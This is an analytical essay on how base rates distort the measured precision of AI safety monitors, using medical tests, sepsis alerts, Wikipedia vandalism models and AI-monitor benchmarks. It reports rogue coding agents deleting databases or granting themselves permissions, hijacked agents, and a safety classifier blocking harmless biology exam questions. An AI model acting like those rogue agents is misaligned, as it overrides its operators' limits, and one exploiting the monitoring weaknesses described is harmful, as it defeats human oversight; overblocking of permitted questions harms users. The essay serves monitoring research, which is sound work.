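base rate = (q − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This works even for an inaccurate monitor, as long as its hit rate and false-alarm rate differ. But when events are rare, a slight departure from label shift can cause a large error in the estimate. In segment A, the monitor flags 1.0089% of conversations, so the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.01%. If the false-alarm rate in A were really 1.1% and the developer still assumed 1%, the estimate would be 0.12%, twelve times too high.

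The spectrum effect is a change in hit or false-alarm rates that occurs because the events or harmless items differ in kind. It can arise in two ways:

- **Events differ in severity.** Misuse by accounts already under investigation may be more blatant than misuse in consumer chat, which makes it easier to catch and raises the hit rate.
- **Harmless items resemble events more.** An investigated account that turns out to be innocent probably did something that looked suspicious, so the false-alarm rate is higher there. Some AI safety tests include lookalike requests for the same reason.

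The second mechanism usually affects the likelihood ratio of an alert more. If the hit rate in C rose from 90% to 99%, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 90 to 99, whereas a false-alarm rate of 5% lowers it from 90 to 18.

Both mechanisms can have the same cause. Doctors diagnose many diseases by whether a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, exceeds a cutoff. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a population in which the average level of such a trait changes but the cutoff stays fixed. As the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity (the hit rate) falls and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate) rises. Each varies by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios change tenfold.

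A similar calculation shows how this could affect a monitor. Suppose the dangerousness of requests follows a normal distribution in each segment, and every request above a fixed cutoff counts as an event. The monitor estimates dangerousness with a random error whose standard deviation is half that of dangerousness itself, and flags requests whose estimate exceeds the same cutoff.

| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
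|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 15% | 5.8 |
| 5% | 75% | 3.5% | 21 |

The monitor's measurement error is the same in both segments. But where events are common, a larger share of harmless requests lie just below the cutoff, and the monitor often wrongly flags these as events.

### Thousands of diagnostic studies

In 2013, Leeflang and colleagues examined 23 meta-analyses of medical tests to see whether accuracy varied with prevalence. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Some changes reached 40 percentage points. For CT scans for blood clots in the lung, for example, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% at the lowest prevalence (25%) to 98% at the highest (82%), while specificity fell from 97% to 58%. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from about 25 to 2.4.

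Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using 6,909 studies from 552 medical meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They left out case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately and so don't reflect real prevalence. They sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence and compared test accuracy between the groups, adjusting for medical specialty, type of test, setting and risk of bias.

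| Prevalence group within the meta-analysis | Odds of detecting a sick patient, relative to the lowest group | Odds of clearing a healthy patient, relative to the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 0.74 (0.69–0.80) |
| Third | 1.32 (1.23–1.41) | 0.65 (0.60–0.70) |
| Highest | 1.47 (1.37–1.58) | 0.47 (0.44–0.51) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. By these ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest group would have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest group. The likelihood ratio of a positive result would fall from 8 to 4.5.

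Doctors may use lower thresholds where a disease is common, which would also raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. Murad and colleagues list differences in thresholds among the possible causes. But if thresholds were the whole explanation, the gain in sensitivity should roughly offset the loss in specificity. Multiplying the two ratios for the highest group gives 1.47 × 0.47 = 0.69, so the test's odds ratio falls by almost a third. This suggests that tests separate sick from healthy patients less well in studies with higher prevalence, though the check is rough because the two ratios come from separate models and the odds ratio can vary along a test's ROC curve.

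These ratios are averages over very different tests. In a second analysis, which modelled sensitivity and specificity together, the estimated effect of prevalence on specificity was about twelve times as strong for blood tests as for imaging, though the blood-test estimate was very uncertain. The average ratios are therefore unsuitable for correcting an AI monitor's scores, but they do show that constant hit and false-alarm rates are a poor default assumption, even for well-studied tests. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews explicitly discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

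### One sepsis model in different hospitals

Many American hospitals use software that alerts staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), by Lyons and colleagues, evaluated the model at nine hospitals. The study used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 and found that the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

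Performance was also worse where more patients had several health conditions or cancer. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the researchers' view that this may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from other symptoms in sicker patients, which is the lookalike mechanism. They suggested that such models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals", where patients are less severely ill.

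Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores it produced during actual care. The new version did better than the first at every site, but its performance still varied greatly between sites. To compare them, the researchers set the threshold at each site to give a hit rate of 60%.

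| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| ROC area | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio, calculated from precision and sepsis rate | 3.5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

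Precision is highest in Oregon, but an alert there multiplies the odds of sepsis by only about 5, compared with 14 at MetroHealth.

The two sites with the highest sepsis rates have the lowest ROC areas. However, Oregon has more sepsis than Michigan and a higher ROC area, so the base rate can't be the whole explanation. Wong and colleagues note that Michigan and Oregon contributed data only from large specialist centres, where patients have more complex illnesses. They also think the model is better at recognising infections acquired outside hospital, which tend to appear early, in the emergency department. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations, especially since each site had adjusted the model to its own historical data.

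Even the ranking of the sites depends on the unit of analysis. The table counts each hospital encounter once. If we instead evaluate every score the model produced, based on whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay, Emory's ROC area drops to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79.

Other evaluations from 2026 also show that similar base rates don't guarantee similar results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospitalisations with a sepsis rate of 3.3%, close to Emory's. At a hit rate of 62%, the false-alarm rate was 12.4% and precision was 14.5%, so an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by 5, compared with 9 at Emory.

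Differences also occur within a single hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. These percentages are a crude measure because significance also depends on the number of patients. Fixed-rule scores also distinguished patients with sepsis less well in services where their component variables were weakly associated with it, while machine-learning models performed more consistently across services.

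### Vandalism detection across Wikipedia's languages

Wikipedia has a separate edition for each language, so it closely resembles a product with many segments. Volunteers undo, or revert, edits they consider harmful, and models that estimate the probability of a revert help them decide which edits to check first.

Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained one model on edits from 47 language editions made in the first half of 2022. The share of reverted edits ranged from 1% in Esperanto to 27% in Hindi. Editions with more anonymous edits tended to have more reverts, and the model tended to have a lower area under the ROC curve on them.

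This is plausible because the model relies heavily on whether an editor is anonymous. A simple rule that flags every anonymous edit had an ROC area of 0.75 across all users but 0.50, no better than chance, among anonymous users. The best model for all users fell from 0.88 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Anonymity is a less useful signal if most suspicious edits in a language, and many harmless ones, come from anonymous users.

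The newest evaluation is in *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work. It uses edits made since August 2024 and gives the four counts for each edition. *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*, also on Phabricator, explains the method: draw an ROC curve for each edition and choose the threshold at which the model flags 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

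| Edition | Reverted edits | Threshold | Hit rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.2% | 0.26 | 80% | 1% | 5.2 |
| German | 4.0% | 0.56 | 80% | 18% | 5.3 |
| Lithuanian | 4.5% | 0.35 | 97% | 23% | 6.5 |
| Malay | 7.6% | 0.94 | 30% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Croatian | 8.9% | 0.52 | 92% | 37% | 6.1 |
| Hindi | 12.7% | 0.88 | 57% | 36% | 3.8 |

A flag is more informative in Urdu than in Hindi, even though precision is 1% in Urdu and 36% in Hindi. Malay and Croatian have similar base rates, but the model flags 30% of reverted edits in one and 92% in the other.

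Each threshold is the score that 15% of unreverted edits in that language reach, so a high threshold means that the model gives many harmless edits high scores. Across 26 editions with complete counts, the rank correlation between the threshold and the share of reverted edits is 0.76. Harmless edits therefore tend to get higher scores where reverts are common, which contradicts label shift. If all editions used the German threshold of 0.56, the false-alarm rate would be above 15% in Hindi and below 15% in Urdu.

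By contrast, the hit rate at these thresholds correlates only weakly with the base rate (rank correlation about −0.2). The base rate is a poor guide to how well the model separates good edits from bad ones in an edition, even though it predicts fairly well how high the scores tend to be.

The Welsh edition is one exception to the first pattern. In the earlier run, from May 2025, 17% of its edits had been reverted, a higher share than in any of the 26 editions above, but the threshold was only 0.11. Even so, the model missed almost half of the reverted edits. Perhaps many of the missed edits looked ordinary, but we can't tell from the counts why people reverted them.

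The developers also planned to exclude editions where the model had an unacceptable false-alarm rate. Once every threshold has been set to produce the same false-alarm rate, this criterion can't identify the editions where the model performs poorly. Poor performance then results in a low hit rate, as it does in Malay.

Automoderator automatically reverts edits and lets each community choose its threshold, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. For the multilingual model, developers estimated an error rate of about 10% at a score of 0.65 and about 1% at 0.87. The 0.87 threshold may need refinement for each wiki, according to the same source. That caution seems justified, given how much the thresholds in the table vary.

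### How labels can imitate a spectrum effect

Differences between sites don't prove that a higher base rate makes a monitor worse. The sites also differ in their mix of cases and in how people decide what counts as an event, and labelling errors alone can produce the pattern in the medical studies.

Suppose the invented monitor's true hit and false-alarm rates are the same everywhere, but reviewers mistakenly label one in a thousand harmless items as an event. In segment A, this adds about 1,000 false events to the 100 real ones, and the monitor flags only about ten of the false ones. Its measured hit rate falls from 90% to 9%. The same error reduces the measured hit rate to 46% in B, but only to 88% in C. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that the monitor catches a much larger share of events where they are common.

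Events that reviewers miss raise the measured false-alarm rate, mainly where events are common. If reviewers wrongly label 20 of the 100 events in C as harmless, and the monitor flags 18 of those, its measured false-alarm rate nearly doubles from 1% to 1.9%. Missing the same share of events in A makes almost no difference. Together, the two kinds of labeling error make sensitivity appear to rise and specificity appear to fall with prevalence, as Murad and colleagues found. They mention imperfect reference standards as a possible explanation, but it's impossible to tell from their data how much of the association is due to real differences between patients.

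The sepsis studies have similar problems. Wong and colleagues identified cases from clinical records, partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Untreated cases therefore didn't count, and an alert could have led to a recorded case by prompting those orders. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model's introduction, which makes a large such effect less likely. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one model's discrimination and precision varied substantially with the definition of sepsis, even within a single health system.

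On Wikipedia, reverts aren't always a reliable sign of vandalism because they depend on what volunteers do. If an edition has few active volunteers, bad edits may stay in place, so its measured base rate will be too low and some of the model's correct flags will count as false alarms. In Hindi, 27% of edits were reverted in the 2022 data and 13% in the newer data, but this doesn't show that vandalism halved, because the researchers also selected edits differently for the two datasets.

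### Comparing curves and likelihood ratios

A developer can check how far label shift holds by labelling items from each segment under the same rules, preferably with the same reviewers, and drawing an ROC curve for each. Marking the current threshold on every curve matters because two segments can have identical curves but very different hit and false-alarm rates at the same threshold.

| Result | Likely reason | Consequence |
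|---|---|---|
| The curves match, and so do the points for the common threshold | Label shift is plausible | The developer can use one set of hit and false-alarm rates and adjust only for the base rate |
| The curves match, but the points differ | Scores run higher in one segment | Separate thresholds can equalise the hit and false-alarm rates |
| The curves differ | Events, harmless items or labels differ in kind | Each segment needs its own rates, and a new threshold cannot remove the difference |

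The developer should also calculate the likelihood ratio of an alert in each segment, with a confidence interval. For example, *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay*, a meta-analysis of a test for a bowel infection, reports a likelihood ratio for a positive result of 25.1 (95% interval 11.7 to 53.8) in studies with a prevalence below 15% and 21.2 (16.7 to 26.9) in studies with a prevalence above 15%.

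The similar values suggest that the test works about equally well in both settings, but the estimate is imprecise. Their ratio is 1.18, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.6, so the test could be half as informative at low prevalence or more than twice as informative. Wikipedia's samples are large enough for a firmer conclusion. If edits are independent, the intervals are about 5.0 to 5.3 for Urdu and 3.7 to 3.9 for Hindi, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

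Most AI developers will have far fewer known events, so their intervals will be wider whichever method they use. They can learn about false alarms more easily, from the flag rates in segments A and B. If the monitor flagged 3% of runs in B instead of the expected 1.1%, either its false-alarm rate would be close to 3% or the base rate would be above 2%, more than twenty times the assumed value. Labelling a small random sample of the flagged runs would usually show which.

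To compare hit rates, investigators have to search every segment equally thoroughly for events that the monitor missed. If they examine every account in C but only flagged conversations in A, they will find no misses in A, and the measured hit rate there will be 100% no matter how many events the monitor missed.

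## Benchmark experiments: AI monitors recalculated at deployment base rates

Unlike the base rate in a hospital or a Wikipedia edition, a benchmark's base rate is chosen by its builders. They usually set it near 50%, because a test with few harmful items would give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. Precision and F1 both depend on that choice, so a developer can't tell from either how many alerts will be real in deployment.

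F1 can even rank a useless monitor above a useful one. *PreAct-Bench* pairs each unethical agent run with an ethical one, so a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B, score almost exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. GPT-4o averages 0.613, although its published precision implies that it raised no false alarms in four of the five areas. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that flags every run would have an F1 of 0.15, while the F1 of a monitor without false alarms would stay the same.

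### Rogue coding agents at 8.1% and 0.1%

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for coding agents that go rogue, for example by deleting a database or giving themselves extra permissions. Language models generated the runs from 127 incident patterns. The main test has 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of matching tasks. The main monitor, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) that judges the agent's work step by step, flagged 103 of the rogue runs (a hit rate of 95.4%) and six of the clean ones (a false-alarm rate of 5.6%).

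In the test itself, 94% of the judge's alerts were correct. Felicia and colleagues recalculated this for a base rate of 8.1%, which they consider realistic:

precision = 0.954 × 0.081 ÷ (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) = 0.60

In the invented segment B, where 0.1% of coding-agent runs are real events, the same judge would flag 95 of the 100 events and raise about 5,600 false alarms, so its precision would be about 1.7%. The table shows the same calculation for other monitors in the study.

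| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 50% | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Judge with another model (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.9% | 98 | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 53% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 23 behavioural rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.96 | 49% | 8% | 0.1% |
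| Judge (GPT-4.1-mini) on a larger test set | 62% | 36.4% | 1.7 | 63% | 13% | 0.2% |

The figures for the 0.1% base rate are very uncertain because the test has so few clean runs. o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 0.9% comes from a single false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.02% to 5%, so o4-mini's precision at a 0.1% base rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 79%.

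The last row shows a bigger problem, which is that error rates also change with the test set. On this set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge had a far lower hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 36.4%, while the text patterns' false-alarm rate fell from 77.8% to 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made the runs too easy for the patterns and too hard for the judge. This explanation is more convincing for the patterns than for the judge. Either way, at a base rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision is 60% with the earlier error rates and 13% with these, so changing the base rate in the formula corrects only one of the differences between a benchmark and deployment.

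The 60% also combines figures from two different populations. The base rate comes from a corpus of 7,935 runs, in which 91% of the harmless runs are ordinary ones with no rogue counterpart. The false-alarm rate comes only from harmless runs that have a rogue counterpart. If ordinary runs look less suspicious, the judge would raise fewer false alarms on them, and its precision would be higher than 60%.

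### What makes a base rate realistic

The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs that Felicia and colleagues put into their corpus. They call it conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, such as 23.9% in ToolEmu and 62.5% to 82.2% in AgentHarm. But those benchmarks test agents on risky or harmful tasks, so they don't measure how often agents go rogue during routine work.

The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is better sourced, but it is the approximate share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic, while the benchmark covers unethical behavior by agents, often over many steps. *PreAct-Bench* cites ToxicChat and WildChat for the figure, two collections of conversations published in 2023 and 2024. A footnote describes malicious queries as only the closest available proxy for the agents' behavior.

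At a base rate of 8%, none of the seven models in the benchmark's main comparison both caught at least 75% of unethical runs and reached a precision of 70%. Gemma3-27B caught 86%, but its precision was only 35%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 14%. GPT-5.4 caught 69% with a precision of 100%. That precision is uncertain, because even a monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless runs could have a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a monitor with GPT-5.4's hit rate would have a precision of 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

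A realistic base rate has to come from the segment in question and use the same event definition and unit as the monitor's error rates. Developers rarely have this figure before deployment, so a range reflects their uncertainty better than a single value. For the GPT-4.1-mini judge, precision is 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, 15% at 1%, 1.7% at 0.1% and 0.17% at 0.01%. Production flag rates can rule out some assumed base rates. For example, if this judge flagged 2% of runs, the base rate could not be above 2.1%.

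### Whether rankings carry over to other base rates

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, claim that a developer who doesn't know the base rate can still learn which program is best at finding fabricated citations in scientific papers. Their main test set has 1,119 bibliography entries, 54% of them false. For real submissions, they assume a base rate of about 2%. When they varied this rate from 1% to 5%, precision changed greatly but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. They say this is because the base rate cancels out when one compares two programs.

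At any given base rate, the odds before an alert are the same for every program, so by Bayes' rule in odds form, ranking programs by precision always means ranking them by likelihood ratio. The F1 ranking, however, can change with the base rate, as a recalculation from the published hit and false-alarm rates shows.

| Program | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% | F1 at 54% | F1 at 2% |
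|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16% | 0.63 | **0.24** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 87% | 10% | **0.89** | 0.19 |
| Lookup of document identifiers only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 86% | 9% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.05 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has twice the F1 of the simple lookup on the benchmark, but less than half the lookup's F1 at a base rate of 2%. Their scores are equal at a base rate of about 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 on F1 when the base rate falls below about 6.5%. The rankings change because F1 favors programs that flag a lot when half the entries are false, but depends mostly on false alarms when almost none are. At such low base rates, the F1 ranking approaches the ranking by likelihood ratio.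 Kim and colleagues therefore compare F1 only within one test set.

F1 can also rise when a monitor has not improved. Allowing GPT-5.1 to search citation databases raised its F1 on the benchmark from 0.77 to 0.82. The hit rate rose from 84% to 97%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, so the likelihood ratio stayed at 2.0. At a base rate of 2%, both versions have an F1 of 0.076.

The precision ranking is valid only for fixed thresholds, and it doesn't settle which program to use. Among 1,000 citations, 20 of them false, Gemini 2.5 Pro would find about 10 of the false ones and raise 49 false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find about 18 and raise 158. Sonnet would raise about 12 more false alarms for each additional false citation it found. That may be worthwhile for a conference with plenty of reviewers, and Kim and colleagues agree that costs and reviewer capacity can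 justify ranking by hit rate instead.

The ranking also requires the error rates to stay the same, and in this study they often didn't:

- **Newer papers.** GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine entries in the main test set, which mostly cover papers from 2021 to 2023, but 75.9% of those for papers from 2024 and 2025. Even if it caught every false entry among the newer ones, its likelihood ratio there would be at most 1.3. Two Claude models showed almost no such increase.
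- **Changes in hosted models.** The false-alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7 on the main test set was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.
- **Wording of the prompt.** In a smaller test of four models, different prompts changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' order barely changed, but at a base rate of 2% a shift of that size can easily halve precision.
- **Definition of the event.** A different program came first when flags on real papers cited with wrong details counted as false alarms.

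The assumed 2% base rate depends on whether the unit is a paper or a citation. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference, or 1.1% of papers. If each of these contained two fabricated citations and the average paper had 40 references, about 0.05% of citations would be fabricated, and at that rate even Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a precision of only 0.5%. The share among all submissions may well be higher, since the audit covered only papers that had passed review.

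### Which harmless items a test contains

Defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a monitor for cyber misuse can have very different false-alarm rates depending on whose harmless requests it reads. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore measured false alarms separately on four kinds of harmless material:

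- ordinary short prompts, mainly from user traffic, with only coding prompts in the test set
- harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened, which cybersecurity experts selected and labelled
- synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious
- coding requests embedded in very long stretches of program code

The study compares language models, which read the prompt, with probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model receiving the prompt. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and the probe the researchers selected for further experiments both missed 8.6% of short attack requests. Their false alarms were distributed very differently. The figures below give the resulting precision at a base rate of 0.1%.

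| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False-alarm rate, harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Precision if 1% of harmless requests are security questions | 17% | 11% |
| Precision if 10% are | 5% | 7% |
| Precision if 50% are | 1.3% | 2.4% |

An alert from Flash multiplies the odds of an attack by about 300 when the alternative is an ordinary prompt, but only by 6.5 when the alternative is a harmless security question. Flash is more precise than the probe as long as security questions make up less than about 5% of harmless requests, and less precise above that. A consumer chat service and a product for security teams could therefore need different monitors even if their base rates were equal.

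Attacks can differ between segments too. In the same comparison, an ordinary attention probe, an older design, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues combine these error rates into a weighted average, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on the lookalike security material. They explain that real attacks are very rare, that false alarms on ordinary prompts should almost never happen, and that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. A security company would probably disagree with the last judgement, because security questions are its ordinary traffic.

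Because the weights apply to error rates rather than error counts, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss depends on the base rate, as it does for the Peirce score. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of misses, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms in segment A, 100 in B and only two in C. A developer who wants the same trade-off between misses and false alarms in every segment would have to adjust the weights to each base rate.

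Pramod and colleagues also tested harmless runs in which the agent refuses a harmful request at the point where it would have to act. When instructed to judge the agent's actions, most models flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but a developer looking for malicious users might well count them as hits.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

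Pramod and colleagues leave out F1 and report recall (the hit rate) at the most sensitive threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs. They argue that a developer can handle only a limited number of false alarms and should catch as much misuse as possible within that limit. This score does not depend on the base rate, so they do not have to assume one.

The ROC area can also hide differences between monitors. On harmful tasks that a user had split into several requests, two monitors with ROC areas of 0.904 and 0.911 caught 78% and 94% of harmful runs within the budget. On hijacked agents, one monitor had no usable threshold because even its strictest setting flagged 63% of harmless runs.

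The case for such a score is strongest when events are rare. If a monitor catches 90% of events, at least half of its alerts are real only if its false-alarm rate is at most 0.009% in segment A, 0.09% in B or 4.7% in C. The part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates below 0.09% contributes at most 0.0009 to the total area under the curve. A monitor could therefore have an ROC area of 0.999 and catch no events at any threshold that would be practical in B.

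By this standard, a cap of 10% is far too loose for most traffic. One monitor in the study caught 95.6% of events at that cap, but its precision would be about 1% in segment B and 0.1% in segment A. Scores at several caps, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, would be more useful because readers could pick the one that suits each segment.

The difficulty is that low caps require many harmless test items.

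| Test set | Harmless items | Rate that one false alarm represents | Expected false alarms at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felicia and colleagues, main test | 108 | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, main test set | 513 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| Pramod and colleagues, divided tasks | about 525 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| Kramár and colleagues, ordinary short prompts | 33,132 | 0.003% | 33 |

An evaluator needs about 3,000 harmless items without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below the 0.009% that segment A requires takes about 33,000, roughly the size of the largest set in the table. Estimating recall at such a low false-alarm cap is even harder, because the few most suspicious-looking harmless items determine the threshold. With 1,000 harmless items, the threshold for a 0.1% cap depends on one or two of them. ROC area uses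 every item and is much more stable, so it is worth reporting alongside recall at low caps.

Presumably harmless prompts are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but some may be attacks. If 0.1% of 33,132 such prompts were attacks and a monitor caught 90% of them, about 30 correct detections would be counted as false alarms. That would add 0.09 percentage points to the monitor's measured false-alarm rate, making a cap of 0.1% almost impossible to meet. Evaluators should therefore manually check the flagged prompts that are labelled harmless, which is feasible because a low cap leaves few of them.

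Evaluators should also choose the threshold on data separate from the test data. Pramod and colleagues tested this with a stricter score, which counts an alert only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harm is complete. When they set the threshold on other harmless runs instead of the test data, the share of divided tasks with a timely alert fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

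The timing of alerts can matter more than the choice of cap. The monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful runs on divided tasks raised a timely first alert in only 16.6%, mostly because it reacted too early. In the tests by Felicia and colleagues, the text patterns flagged 86% of rogue runs, but more than three quarters of those alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Ordinary recall counts any alert on a rogue run as a hit, even if it was a reaction to harmless code, so the precision calculated from that recall can be too high at every base rate.

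## Observation of deployed AI monitors

A deployed monitor runs on real traffic at its real base rate, which no benchmark can guarantee. This traffic is unlabelled, so developers can count the items the monitor flags, but they usually don't know how many of those are real events or how many real events it missed. Most published production figures are therefore flag rates, which are easy to overinterpret.

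### One observed number and three unknowns

Every flag is either a hit or a false alarm, so:

**flag rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate**

The developer observes only the flag rate on the left-hand side. Many combinations of values on the right-hand side produce the same rate. For example, these four hypothetical monitors each flag exactly 1% of all items.

| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
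|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.99% | 0.9% | 91 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 9,801 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.53% | 50% | 19 |

One of these monitors is nearly perfect and another flags items at random, but both would produce the same number of alerts for the developer. The flag rate only sets upper limits on the number of false alarms and, if the hit rate is known, on the base rate.

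When events are rare, the flag rate is also almost useless for detecting a broken monitor. In segment A of the invented example, the monitor flags 10,089 of 1,000,000 conversations, and 90 of those flags are for real events. If it missed every event but raised the same false alarms, the count would fall to 9,999. Chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by about 100, so nobody would notice the drop. In segment C, where events are common, the same failure would cut the number of flags from 109 to 19.

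### Claude Fable 5 at launch

At launch on 9 June 2026, most alerts on Claude Fable 5 caused a fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic based its figure of less than 5% of sessions on "early data". It published the figure on launch day, so most of the data presumably came from testers and early customers rather than the general public.

The average also covers very different topics. Anthropic deliberately made most biology and chemistry requests fall back so that it could release the model before it had a more precise classifier. A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of the effect on users. It put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

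| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% mostly reflects its choice of subjects, because four of its eight subjects were close to biology or chemistry. The safeguards blocked 72% of questions in those four subjects, including one about natural selection in giraffes. If such questions made up 5% of ordinary traffic and the safeguards blocked nothing else, the overall flag rate would be 3.6%. A company can therefore accurately report a flag rate below 5% even if its safeguards block most questions from a user who studies biology.

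The test is too small for finer comparisons. The higher blocking rate for high-school biology than for virology is presented as a key finding, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The safeguards blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions, but the true blocking rate for such questions could still be as high as 22%.

The classifier also changed quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch. When the journalist repeated the question soon afterwards, he got a normal answer.

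Evidence about missed attacks came from different tests. With the classifiers on and no attempt to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tasks. In an outside partner's test, it complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when they were combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results suggest a high hit rate for attacks of this kind, though the model may have refused some of the partner's requests on its own.

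Neither the exam questions nor the attack tasks can show the base rate in Fable's traffic, and real requests may look quite different from the test items. For instance, a multiple-choice question about computer security is very unlike a request to debug a network tool.

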